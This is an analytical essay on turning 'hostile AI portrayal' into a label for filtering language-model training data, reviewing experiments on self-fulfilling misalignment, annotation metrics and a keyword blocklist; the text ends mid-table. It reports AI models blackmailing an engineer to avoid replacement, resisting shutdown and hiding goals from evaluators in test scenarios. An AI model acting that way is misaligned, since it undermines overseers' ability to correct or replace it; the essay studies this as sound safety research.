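# Operationalizing "Hostile AI Portrayal" as a Text Classification Label

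## Why label text for hostile AI, and how labels are judged

"Hostile AI portrayal" is a proposed label for text, mainly for documents used to train language models. It can mean text that shows an AI system acting against people or intending to, such as a film script in which the ship's computer kills the crew, or a report on a model that lied to its operators. It can also mean text whose author criticizes or opposes AI, its makers or its uses. To label text by either meaning, someone has to write a rule that different people and programs will apply to the same document with the same result.

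Interest in a label for hostile AI portrayal comes from how developers train language models. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on many accounts of treacherous AI, and then told that it is an AI, becomes more likely to behave treacherously. Developers first train a model to predict text from a pretraining corpus, a large body of mostly web text. This corpus contains decades of stories about murderous machines and, more recently, a technical literature on how AI systems might deceive or escape their makers. Developers often follow this with midtraining, a shorter stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. They then turn the text predictor into an assistant through further training, known as post-training.

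### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

This suspicion is called self-fulfilling misalignment. "Misaligned" here describes behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), a short post published in March 2025 by the researcher Alex Turner under his pen name, popularized the idea. Turner claimed that a capable model is more likely to take on bad goals if its training text includes, say, a blog post predicting that capable models will have them. He called for a dataset to measure existing models, then small comparisons of possible remedies, and then a large trial at an industry lab, with each step going ahead only if the previous one gave a positive signal.

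Replies to the post objected that a filter could remove every hostile AI from the corpus and still leave much of what models learn about self-preservation, if they learn it from ordinary human stories. Part of the post's evidence came from influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. For an output in which an AI said it preferred to keep running, the top-ranked document was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One commenter, Bronson Schoen, noticed that the next most influential passage contained no AI and described an exhausted man in front of a snake, resolving to face death.

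Another commenter, Raemon, expected a sufficiently capable system to rediscover deception regardless of what its developers had removed. TurnTrout replied that this misses the point, because the worry is about a model's tendency to deceive, not whether it knows about deception. Text in which AIs deceive might strengthen whatever in the model produces deception. I can't settle this disagreement by argument alone, but the two positions predict different things, so experiments were the natural next step.

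*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues), published in January 2026, was the first controlled test. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got the unfiltered corpus. The second got the corpus after a keyword filter had removed documents about AI. The other two got the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

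The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. A language model had written the scenarios from AI safety texts. Of these, 2,671 were based on articles and similar material, and the researchers also used them as seeds for the synthetic documents. The other 1,503 were based on textbook chapters. The researchers made no synthetic documents for this second set, so that they could use it to test whether an effect carried over to new questions.

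| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The case for filtering rests on the second row, which shows a sizeable fall on both sets of questions. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, including friendly and neutral text, so the fall doesn't show what removing only the hostile portrayals would do. The third row tests hostile text more directly, and the effect is weak. The researchers wrote thousands of misaligned documents for each article question, which moved the result by six points on those questions and not at all on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so it is hard to say whether an average of 45% or 51% reflects a leaning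 or indifference.

After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had seen aligned-AI documents chose badly on 9% of the article questions, against 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. The model that had seen misaligned-AI documents also did better than the unfiltered one, although a simple version of the hypothesis predicts that it would do worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They could afford only one training run per condition, and their questions measure which of two actions a model picks, rather than what it does when it has tools and a long task.

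Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a view close to the hypothesis while investigating why one of its own models misbehaved. In tests on fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4, its leading model of 2025, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that a gap in post-training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude's safety training at that stage was chat without tools, whereas the test scenarios involved tools. They argue that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other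 than Claude.

The company stated this more firmly in public. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) quotes its statement that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Anthropic's researchers trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. With a large, well-made set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Hardly any of the stories resembled the blackmail test, so the fall suggests that documents can shift behaviour well outside their own subject. It does not show where the bad behaviour came from, because the experiments that Kutasov and colleagues report did not remove hostile portrayals from the pretraining corpus. In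 the basic story experiment, the comparison model got no extra training, not even an equal amount of neutral fiction. A remedy can work without reversing the original cause, and the researchers also reduced misaligned behaviour to very low rates with a small set of chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas.

The least encouraging result for the hypothesis comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. Its researchers used synthetic documents published by Tice and colleagues to train a model the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. One copy was midtrained on 230,000 documents with aligned AIs, another on the same number with misaligned AIs, and a third skipped midtraining. All three were then post-trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training that might blur the comparison.

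On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together than in the earlier study. On more realistic chat tests, the difference between good and bad documents mostly disappeared, and where it remained it did not always favour the good ones. Both kinds of midtraining left the model as well behaved as the untouched copy or better. On agentic tasks, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers guess that documents about alignment failures make the topic more salient to a model, whether the story ends well or badly. If so, a label that separates hostile from friendly portrayals would sort documents by a property that matters little for these outcomes. The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the same text might have more effect if it came earlier, in pretraining.

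The documents' effects lasted at Anthropic but faded at OpenAI, perhaps because the texts differed (Anthropic's dwelt on reasons and character) or because the later training did (Anthropic's included work on harmlessness). The later training looks important in light of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which reports midtraining experiments on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The documents in these experiments were unrelated to hostile AI and described an invented charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. The researchers midtrained the largest model on 190 million tokens of this material, then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and the cheapest option always agreed. When they then made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when they repeated the procedure with 164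 of the practice examples (2%) changed to favour the cheap option over the charter. In conversation, the two versions' responses supported the charter about equally. Documents can therefore shape a model's behaviour, but a very small amount of contrary training afterwards can undo the effect without this showing in chat.

I think that text about AI affects how models answer questions that resemble that text, but that its effect on a finished assistant's behaviour is unsettled. The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to remove only the hostile portrayals from a corpus and keep the rest of its AI discussion, but none of these teams did this. To run that experiment, a team would first need a way to identify the hostile documents.

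### What people do with a label

The crudest way to use such a label is to drop every flagged document before training. Any document the label misses can still influence the model, while a wrongly flagged document is lost along with everything useful in it. How much the wrong removals matter depends on what the developer wants from the model. Tice and colleagues flagged about 9% of their pretraining corpus and replaced it by repeating documents they had kept. After post-training, the average score on seven capability benchmarks fell only from 0.49 to 0.48, but those benchmarks do not test knowledge of AI safety. In a reply to TurnTrout, Raemon made the point that people may want AI systems to help align later, more powerful ones, which would be hard for a system that knew nothing about how alignment fails. For a developer with that plan, wrongly removing a safety paper is much worse than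 wrongly removing a film review.

Down-weighting is a milder option than removal. The developer keeps a flagged document but reduces its influence, for instance by sampling it a fifth as often. A wrongly flagged document then loses four fifths of its influence instead of all of it. Down-weighting also suits a classifier (a program that assigns labels) that gives a score rather than a yes or no, since a borderline document can get an intermediate weight.

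A developer can also tag flagged documents, keeping them in the corpus at full weight but adding a marker that identifies the kind of text that follows. The hope is that the model will learn the content without treating it as a guide to its own conduct. A false alarm removes no text but adds the wrong marker, and many false alarms would make the marker uninformative. A missed document goes in as ordinary text, as it would have without the label. Some researchers would go further and rewrite flagged documents, adding context or a comment that the AI in the story acted badly. A false alarm could then add an irrelevant comment to an unrelated document, such as a page about washing machines.

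Counting requires less accuracy on any single document than other uses of the label. A researcher estimating what share of a corpus shows hostile AI can accept many individual mistakes, provided that false alarms and misses roughly balance or that the researcher has measured both and can correct the total. But the count is misleading if the error rate varies with the thing under study. If a classifier catches hostile AI in novels but overlooks it in news reports, a comparison of fiction with journalism will be wrong however large the sample.

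### Measuring a label

Measuring how often labels are wrong requires a standard for which labels are right. For a category like hostile AI portrayal, that standard comes from annotators, who can be people or language models. They label documents by following a codebook, which is a set of written rules with examples. A researcher typically has annotators label a sample, settles their disagreements, and treats the resulting labels as the truth when judging a classifier. Those labels are correct only according to the codebook used.

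Four quantities then describe the classifier's performance and the setting in which it works. In an invented sample of 1,000 documents, 50 show hostile AI by the codebook. The classifier flags 60 documents, including 40 of those 50.

- The base rate is the share of all documents that belong to the category: 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that truly belong: 40 in 60, or about 67%.
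- Recall is the share of documents in the category that the classifier flags: 40 in 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of documents outside the category that it flags anyway: 20 in 950, or about 2%.

The false-positive rate in this sample is 2%, but 33% of flags are mistaken. The first figure divides the 20 mistakes by all the texts that don't belong in the category, and the second divides them by all the flagged texts. The gap widens as the category gets rarer, so precision measured on a sample rich in hostile AI is a poor guide to precision on a web crawl, where such text is scarce. Most classifiers produce a score, and a developer who requires a higher score before flagging will usually gain precision and lose recall. A developer removing documents would set a low threshold to avoid missing any, or a high one to avoid losing good text.

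All of this assumes that annotators agree on the answers, so researchers measure that as well. The obvious measure, the percentage of documents on which two annotators give the same label, flatters them when the category is rare. Two people who each answered "not hostile" to everything would agree perfectly and would have found nothing. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

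κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of documents on which the two annotators agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by luck, if each handed out labels at random but in the same proportions as before. Here is an invented case with 100 documents:

| | Second annotator: hostile | Second annotator: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: hostile** | 10 | 5 |
| **First annotator: not hostile** | 10 | 75 |

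The annotators agree on 10 + 75 = 85 documents, so Po is 0.85. The first annotator called 15% of the documents hostile and the second 20%. By chance, both would say "hostile" on 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the documents and "not hostile" on 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which makes Pe 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, so the 85% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa is this low because, as the table shows, the annotators agreed on only 10 of the 25 documents that at least one of them called hostile.

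Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance. It depends on how common the category is as well as how careful the annotators are. If both annotators had called about half of the documents hostile and still agreed on 85, chance agreement would have been about 0.50 and kappa about 0.70. A kappa from one sample therefore may not hold for a sample with a different mix of documents.

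Cohen's formula works for two annotators who have both labelled every document. Larger projects usually split the documents among many annotators who each label only some of them, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the annotators' disagreement within documents to the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled at random among the documents. An alpha of 0.6 therefore means that the annotators disagree 40% as much as they would by chance. The measure works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which helps when the label is a scale on which "mildly hostile" is closer to "hostile" than to "friendly".

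Annotators can agree closely on a bad label. If a codebook required them to flag every page containing the name HAL 9000, kappa would be close to 1, but they would also flag cinema listings and pub quizzes that only mention the name.

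## What "hostile AI portrayal" can mean

Before writing a labeling rule, a team has to decide whether it is looking for text in which an AI behaves badly (a depiction of hostile AI) or text whose author dislikes AI (a negative stance toward AI). A document can have either without the other, as these invented passages show.

| | No negative stance | Negative stance |
|---|---|---|
| **Depicts hostile AI** | "I have seen the film nine times and still love the ship's computer. It murders the crew in the voice of a man reading a bedtime story." | "The assistant wiped our records and then told us it hadn't. Nobody should sell software that lies to its owners." |
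| **Does not depict hostile AI** | "The museum's chatbot knows the opening hours and can direct you to the café." | "Our hiring algorithm is useless. It ranks applicants about as well as a coin would, at forty times the price." |

A sentiment classifier would flag the complaint about hiring software but not the film review. Someone worried about self-fulfilling misalignment would want the opposite, because the review describes an AI killing people, while the hiring software only ranks applicants badly.

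Filters can easily catch both kinds of text. Tice and colleagues print part of an essay that their keyword filter flagged and that GPT-5.1 also removed in a separate check. The essayist admires AI that helps to diagnose cancer, describes misapplied AI as "dangerous snake oil", and promises a list of six types that ethical developers should avoid. No AI in the printed passage acts against anyone. The removal was correct by the researchers' standard, since they wanted nearly all discussion of AI out of the corpus. But a developer who wanted to remove only portrayals of hostile AI would have lost a piece of ordinary criticism.

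The stance reading is useful for studying how the press covers AI, for example. But an AI company that used it to filter training data would be in the awkward position of removing criticism of its own industry. Self-fulfilling misalignment gives little reason to do that, so the depiction reading is the one worth defining precisely.

### What counts as AI

Chatbots count as AI, and so do robots with minds of their own. Aliens are harder to rule out, even though nobody built them. When Tice and colleagues labelled documents to test their filter, they grouped AI misalignment with "intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans", which also describes alien invasions. They also flagged a podcast transcript in which the guest predicts "genocidal conflict" between humans and any humanlike species of equal intelligence. The researchers present this as a reference to conflict between humans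 and AIs, but there is no mention of AI in the passage they print.

One argument for the wide category is that if a model learns its idea of a nonhuman mind from fiction in general, a treacherous alien might influence it as much as a treacherous computer. But the same argument would also justify including treacherous humans, and the label would then have little to do with AI.

Software that scores loan applications raises the opposite problem. Newspapers call it AI, but it has no goals or dialogue, and few readers would think of it as a character. The golem is harder to classify. In the Jewish legend, a rabbi shapes a servant out of clay and brings it to life, and in some versions it turns violent. Many AI stories have the same plot, in which someone makes a powerful servant and loses control of it. Whether the golem belongs in the category depends on whether a model that has learned it is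 an AI would generalize from a clay servant to itself, and experiments haven't yet shown whether it would.

One workable rule is to count as AI any machine or program that the text presents as choosing what it does. This includes the ship's computer and excludes aliens, golems and loan-scoring formulas. An essay that compares a chatbot to the golem still counts as a hostile AI portrayal if the chatbot turns on people.

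### What counts as hostile

Murder is the clearest kind of hostility, but tests of misalignment mostly concern other behavior. In Tice and colleagues' questions, the tempting wrong answer is typically something like avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, often without anyone getting hurt. A definition that required injury would exclude the documents that most resemble those questions.

"Hostile" also does not mean the same thing as "misaligned". A military drone that picks its own targets and kills them is hostile to people, even when it is doing what its commander wants. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned but not hostile.

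The label works better if it depends on whether the text presents the harm as something the AI system chose, or accepted in pursuing its goal. Requiring an intent to harm would exclude one of the best-known stories in AI safety, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, including people, though it has nothing against them. Ignoring intent altogether would include every report of a self-driving car that failed to see a cyclist. The proposed test includes the paperclip story and excludes the car reports. It also distinguishes a chatbot that lies to an auditor from one that makes up a refund policy by mistake.

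It also excludes most cases of misuse. When a scammer clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the scammer chose the harm and the software only followed instructions. For a similar reason, it excludes another document that Tice and colleagues flagged, a report on a public hearing about military AI. Members of the public argue about how armed forces should use AI, including to reduce civilian casualties, and no AI system in the printed passage chooses anything.

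Stories in which an AI resists shutdown are the hardest to label. Suppose a thief tries to switch off a hospital robot, and the robot fights back because it is keeping a patient alive. Most readers would call the robot a hero, but a developer who fears that models will resist shutdown might worry about this story more than one with a villain, because it makes resistance look admirable. The definition doesn't settle whether the portrayal is hostile, since the robot acts against one person to protect another. The codebook needs a rule for such cases, and if the purpose is to find examples of AIs resisting control, the story should probably count.

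### How much text makes a portrayal

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) frames tasks of this kind as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For hostile AI, an instance could be a document, a scene or a sentence. The choice matters for texts like the podcast transcript, where most of the printed passage advertises a free course on networking and the remark about genocide takes up two sentences. Even if that remark had been about AI, it would be odd to call the whole transcript a portrayal of hostile AI.

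Flagging a document if any passage in it qualifies is simple but works badly for long documents. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its mistakes are independent. A harmless article of 20 passages then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% chance of being falsely flagged, and a harmless novel of 200 passages has an 87% chance. In practice mistakes cluster, since a classifier that misreads one page of a novel will probably misread the next, but longer documents are still more likely to be falsely flagged. Scoring a document by the share of its passages that qualify avoids this problem, but then one brutal scene in a long novel barely changes the score.

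Tice and colleagues split most of their models' training text into windows of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is too short to hold a whole novel. If a ship's computer kills the crew in chapter three and repents in chapter twenty, the murder and the repentance fall in different windows. That is a reason to label passages of about the size of a window, and to keep those labels even if the developer later combines them into a document score. The developer could then cut a single scene and keep the rest of the novel, although what remains may make less sense.

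### From a vague idea to a score

Political scientists have long had similar trouble with words like "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels between a word and a numerical score.

| Level | What it is | For hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a term | Killer robots, lying chatbots, gloomy opinion columns |
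| Systematized concept | The definition that a researcher adopts | Text that shows a machine or program choosing to act against people |
| Indicator | The procedure that produces scores | A codebook and its annotators, or a classifier |
| Score | The result for one case | "Yes" for a particular film review |

On their account, a measurement is valid when the scores capture the ideas in the definition. Whether the definition is good is a separate question, because people can define the same background concept differently without making a measurement error. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes "AI villain data" as text that discusses the expectation that powerful AI will be badly misaligned, whether in science fiction, alignment papers or the news. Filtering out this category would remove the article itself, as its author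 notes, but would leave in a story about an alien invasion, which fits the description that Tice and colleagues used.

Jacobs and Wallach warn in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that disputes about definitions are often mistaken for technical ones. One example is COMPAS, software that scores the risk that an American defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both claims could be true because the two sides defined fairness differently, and no such system can satisfy both definitions when reoffending rates differ between groups. Two teams comparing the error rates of their hostile-AI filters could likewise be using different definitions of "hostile" without realizing it.

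A codebook can omit part of the definition it is meant to apply. Adcock and Collier cite scholars whose definitions of democracy required universal suffrage but whose measures considered only men's right to vote. A hostile-AI codebook would make the same error if the definition covered deception but all the examples showed violence. A codebook can also measure something outside the definition, as when a list of angry words picks up the author's stance. Even when the rules are sound, annotators can mislabel a long story if they see only its first page and the AI's hostile acts come later.

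Looking at scores can also improve the definition. Some Latin American countries qualified as democracies because they held free elections, until scholars noticed that the army still controlled much of the state. The scholars then amended the definition to require that elected governments have real power to govern. The hospital robot might prompt a similar amendment.

Jacobs and Wallach also describe ways to test a measure. Discriminant validity concerns whether the scores unintentionally capture some other concept. The fond film review and the complaint about hiring software are good test material here, because in each the depiction of AI differs from the author's stance. A classifier that gets both wrong is probably measuring stance. Convergent validity concerns whether the scores agree with other measures of the same concept. Agreement can mislead if the measures share a flaw. For example,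 two keyword filters may agree only because both match the word "robot". Predictive validity concerns whether the scores predict something relevant that was not used to produce them. For hostile AI, the obvious candidate is the behaviour of a model trained on the flagged documents.

### Labelling by effect on a model

An alternative approach uses that last test as the definition. A document belongs in the category if training on it makes a model behave worse, regardless of what the document portrays.

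The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to train one model with the document and one without. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so nobody can do this for every page in a corpus, and researchers look for signals that need less computing.

Anthropic's researchers introduced one of these in 2025, the persona vector. It is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the recipe to models without post-training:

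1. Write contrasting prompts. One introduces a character, Alex, who means to cause harm, and the other describes a harmless character. Both put the character in a situation such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet.
2. Have the model continue each prompt many times.
3. Have a second model grade every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that score too low.
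4. Average the activations at one layer of the network for each kind of continuation, and subtract: v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless).

A developer can then run the model over a document, average the activations at the same layer, and measure how far the average extends along v. The score is h̄(document) · v / ‖v‖. A high score means the document puts the model in a state like the one it is in when writing as a villain.

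This signal requires no definition of AI. Alex is human, so a story about a human poisoner could score as high as one about a murderous computer. That is an advantage if models learn self-preservation from human stories, as some replies to TurnTrout's post suggested. But what a text evokes in a model may differ from what the model learns by training on it. In the synthetic documents that improved Tice and colleagues' models, the AI often considered the misaligned action before rejecting it. Such documents might well score high for "evil", but filtering them out would be a mistake.

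The direction is also specific to one model at one point in its training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked four persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could already steer the finished model toward the corresponding traits. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Different ways of prompting for a trait also brought out different facets of it. Two developers could therefore score the same pages for "evil" and rank them differently.

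*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for predicting whether fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset, will make a given model more prone to a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The method doesn't look inside the model. One language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Another reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes toward each failure. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, then combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often the failure in question emerged in earlier training runs, and how often the target model already misbehaves in that way.

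About 80% of the time, the forecast ranks a case where a failure emerged as riskier than one where it didn't. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time, and leading language models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability got it right 48% to 65% of the time.

A classifier checks each example in the dataset against the forecast and removes those that show the predicted fault. The cycle repeats until no forecast risk exceeds its normal level. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and it removed 244. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning.

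| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 conversations removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering worked better than no filtering on all three models, but on GPT-4.1 deleting examples at random worked even better, and the researchers have no tested explanation for this. They regard a shift of about half a point as too small to matter for behaviour, and only Qwen3.5-4B improved by clearly more than that. In long open-ended conversations, they could not distinguish the filtered version of GPT-4.1 from the unfiltered one. Filtering did better when the data contained more of what it was meant to remove. With 100 sycophantic examples planted among 900 ordinary ones, it cut the rise in sycophancy by 26% on one model and 59% on another. These results all come from small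 fine-tuning datasets, which are very different from web pages and novels about AI.

Labelling by effect is attractive because it targets what developers care about, including text that no codebook would catch. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *From Data to Behavior* that neither human annotators nor frontier models can effectively spot, by reading, the signals in a dataset that later produce unintended behaviour. If that holds for pretraining text, a content label will miss some of the harm however good its codebook is. But their method predicts the effect of a whole dataset, and they leave identifying individual bad examples to future work.

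A dataset's effect also varies from model to model. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset accounted for up to 33% of the variation in their outcomes and the particular pairing of model and dataset for up to 40%, though the second figure includes noise. A page that harms one model may therefore be harmless to its successor, and a developer might have to relabel the corpus for every new model, when running a model over billions of pages even once is expensive.

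An effect label is also hard to check. An annotator who disagrees with a codebook can point to the rule and the sentence it gets wrong, but a projection onto a vector offers no rule or reasons to dispute. Forecasts are easier to check because they come with written reasons, but a reader still can't tell from the text alone whether the predicted effect is real.

Defining "hostile AI portrayal" as text that makes models misbehave also makes it true by definition that such portrayals cause misbehavior, so no experiment can test the claim. Adcock and Collier note the same difficulty with democracy, since anyone studying its effect on economic equality has to keep equality out of the definition. A developer who defines the category by what documents depict can still train models with and without those documents to find out whether the label is useful.

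## A keyword filter that was built and used

Tice and colleagues turned a similar category into a rule when they filtered their training data. Their filter is a blocklist, a list of words and patterns whose presence flags a document. They used it to measure how ordinary writing about AI affects a model, and to get data largely free of such writing to which they could add synthetic stories about well-behaved AI. Neither use required a careful distinction between hostile and friendly portrayals. They set out to catch most references to AI systems and nearly all negative portrayals of AI, and accepted that the filter would also remove a lot of other text.

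### The word lists

The blocklist has 685 terms in nine categories.

| Category | Terms | Examples | What a match does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Flags at once |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Flags at once |
| AI labs | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Flags at once |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Flags at once |
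| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | Flags only with a term from one of the four lists below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Flags only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Flags only with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Flags only with an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Flags only with an entity |

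The filter flags any document that contains at least one of the 221 terms in the top four rows. It also flags any document that contains both one of the 128 entities and one of the 336 negative terms, which makes 43,008 possible pairs. The two terms can be anywhere in the document, even in different chapters, and the negative term doesn't have to describe the entity. Matching is case-insensitive.

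Some invented sentences show what follows from these rules, if the patterns are as plain as the published examples.

| Text | Flagged? | Depicts hostile AI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Engineers replaced the burnt-out transformer on Tuesday." | Yes | No |
| "Cosmologists still argue about the anthropic principle." | Yes | No |
| "The club's robot mower broke down, but Saturday's match had five goals." | Yes | No |
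| "Martha sealed the airlock and listened to the knocking until it stopped." (An earlier chapter explains that Martha is the ship's computer.) | Probably not | Yes |

The researchers' breakdown suggests that mistakes like the lawnmower one may be common. Most flags came from the loosest rule, which pairs an entity with a negative term, followed by general AI vocabulary. The twenty most frequent triggers include "machine learning", "transformers", "neural networks" and a pair listed as "Agents & Risk". Tice and colleagues class that pair as AI safety language, which it often is, but insurance agents also write about risk, and so do toxicologists who study chemical agents. That might help explain why biology and ecology are among the main subjects of the flagged text, along with science, software, and military and government topics.

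The lists of names would also flag a page about OpenAI's new office lease just because it names the company, even though the page neither depicts hostile AI nor criticizes anyone. The pretraining text came from DCLM, a web dataset released in 2024. A crawl made today would contain far more pages that name these companies, so the same list would probably flag a larger share of it.

### How the researchers tuned it

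The researchers wrote the list by hand from terms that tend to appear in discussions of misaligned AI, such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator". To check it, they labelled 529 documents. Some of these had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few showed AI behaving well, which was rare in natural text. The positive class contained 230 documents. The researchers aimed for the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

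The list had to catch every positive document, and stories about other intelligent nonhumans counted as positives. A single story about an alien invasion among the 230 could therefore have forced the researchers to add terms unrelated to AI, and every added term applied to the whole corpus.

The 10% limit caps how much data the filter can remove but doesn't measure its accuracy. If 1% of a corpus belonged to the category, a perfect filter would flag only that 1%. Still, in EleutherAI's earlier *Deep Ignorance*, a blocklist for dangerous biology removed about 10% of the training data with little effect on most benchmarks, and the team came to think that filters more often remove too little than too much.

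The 9.30% also appears to be a share of tokens, not documents, because the filtered pretraining corpus had 453.5 billion unique tokens out of 500 billion, a reduction of exactly 9.3%. The share of documents may be lower, because a long document, such as a forum thread with 900 replies, has more chances to contain a matching pair.

### Three flagged documents

Tice and colleagues print three midtraining documents that the blocklist flagged. GPT-5.1 had also removed all three in a separate check.

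One is the report on a public hearing about military AI, which opens with a robot that finds land mines for the army. It fits neither reading of "hostile AI portrayal", because the AI in it doesn't act against anyone and the reporter passes on hopes and concerns without taking a side. The filter was always likely to flag the report, since it mentions robots and AI repeatedly and few articles about armed forces could avoid all 336 negative terms.

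The Next Web's *The 6 unholy AI systems thou shalt not develop* (2020), which calls misapplied AI "dangerous snake oil", comes closest to the stance reading, but it fits only partly because it also praises medical AI. Its summary line, "don't build hate machines", is a criticism of particular products and their makers. A codebook for negative stance would need a rule for authors who like AI in general but object to some uses of it.

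The podcast transcript comes from an episode of The Jordan Harbinger Show with the futurist Byron Reese. On its own, the remark about genocidal conflict fits neither reading, though it matches the researchers' wider positive class. Earlier in the episode, Reese argues that technology which makes people more productive is never bad for them, says that AI gives people "a bigger brain", and can't name a single job that has been eliminated. An annotator who saw the opening would probably label the transcript friendly to AI. But the midtraining document contains only a fragment from much later, with a quiz question added at the end.

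None of the three documents, then, depicts hostile AI, and only the essay is at all negative about AI. The researchers chose them to illustrate the range of flagged text, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. But they do give a reason not to treat a second model's agreement as confirmation, since GPT-5.1 upheld the removal of a balanced report on a public meeting, whatever its instructions were. Tice and colleagues don't report what share of all flags GPT-5.1 upheld.

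### What the figures allow

Catching all 230 positive documents sounds like proof of excellent recall. It would be strong evidence if the documents were a random sample of the positives in the corpus and the researchers had kept them aside while writing the list. If the true recall is R, the chance of catching all 230 is R²³⁰. This chance falls to 5% at

R = 0.05^(1/230) ≈ 0.987

so a researcher could then say with 95% confidence that recall was at least 98.7%.

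Neither condition holds. The researchers tuned the list on these same documents, so a perfect score may only mean that they kept adding terms until the list missed none of them. They also drew the labelled set mainly from DCLM documents that contained science-fiction terms, from LessWrong (a forum that often discusses AI risk), and from a collection of AI safety literature. A list that includes "Skynet" will always catch a document found by searching for "Skynet". This sampling would probably have missed the story about Martha.

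True recall could still be high, because most text about hostile AI probably contains "AI" or "robot" and one of several hundred negative words. But the 230 documents can't show how often that holds in the rest of the web, which includes jokes, game walkthroughs and serial fiction.

Tice and colleagues do not report precision, but the flag rate puts a ceiling on it:

precision = recall × base rate / flag rate

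The filter flagged 9.3% of the corpus. If we generously assume perfect recall, its precision depends only on how much of the corpus truly belongs to the category.

| Share of the corpus that is truly positive | Precision | Share of all other text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
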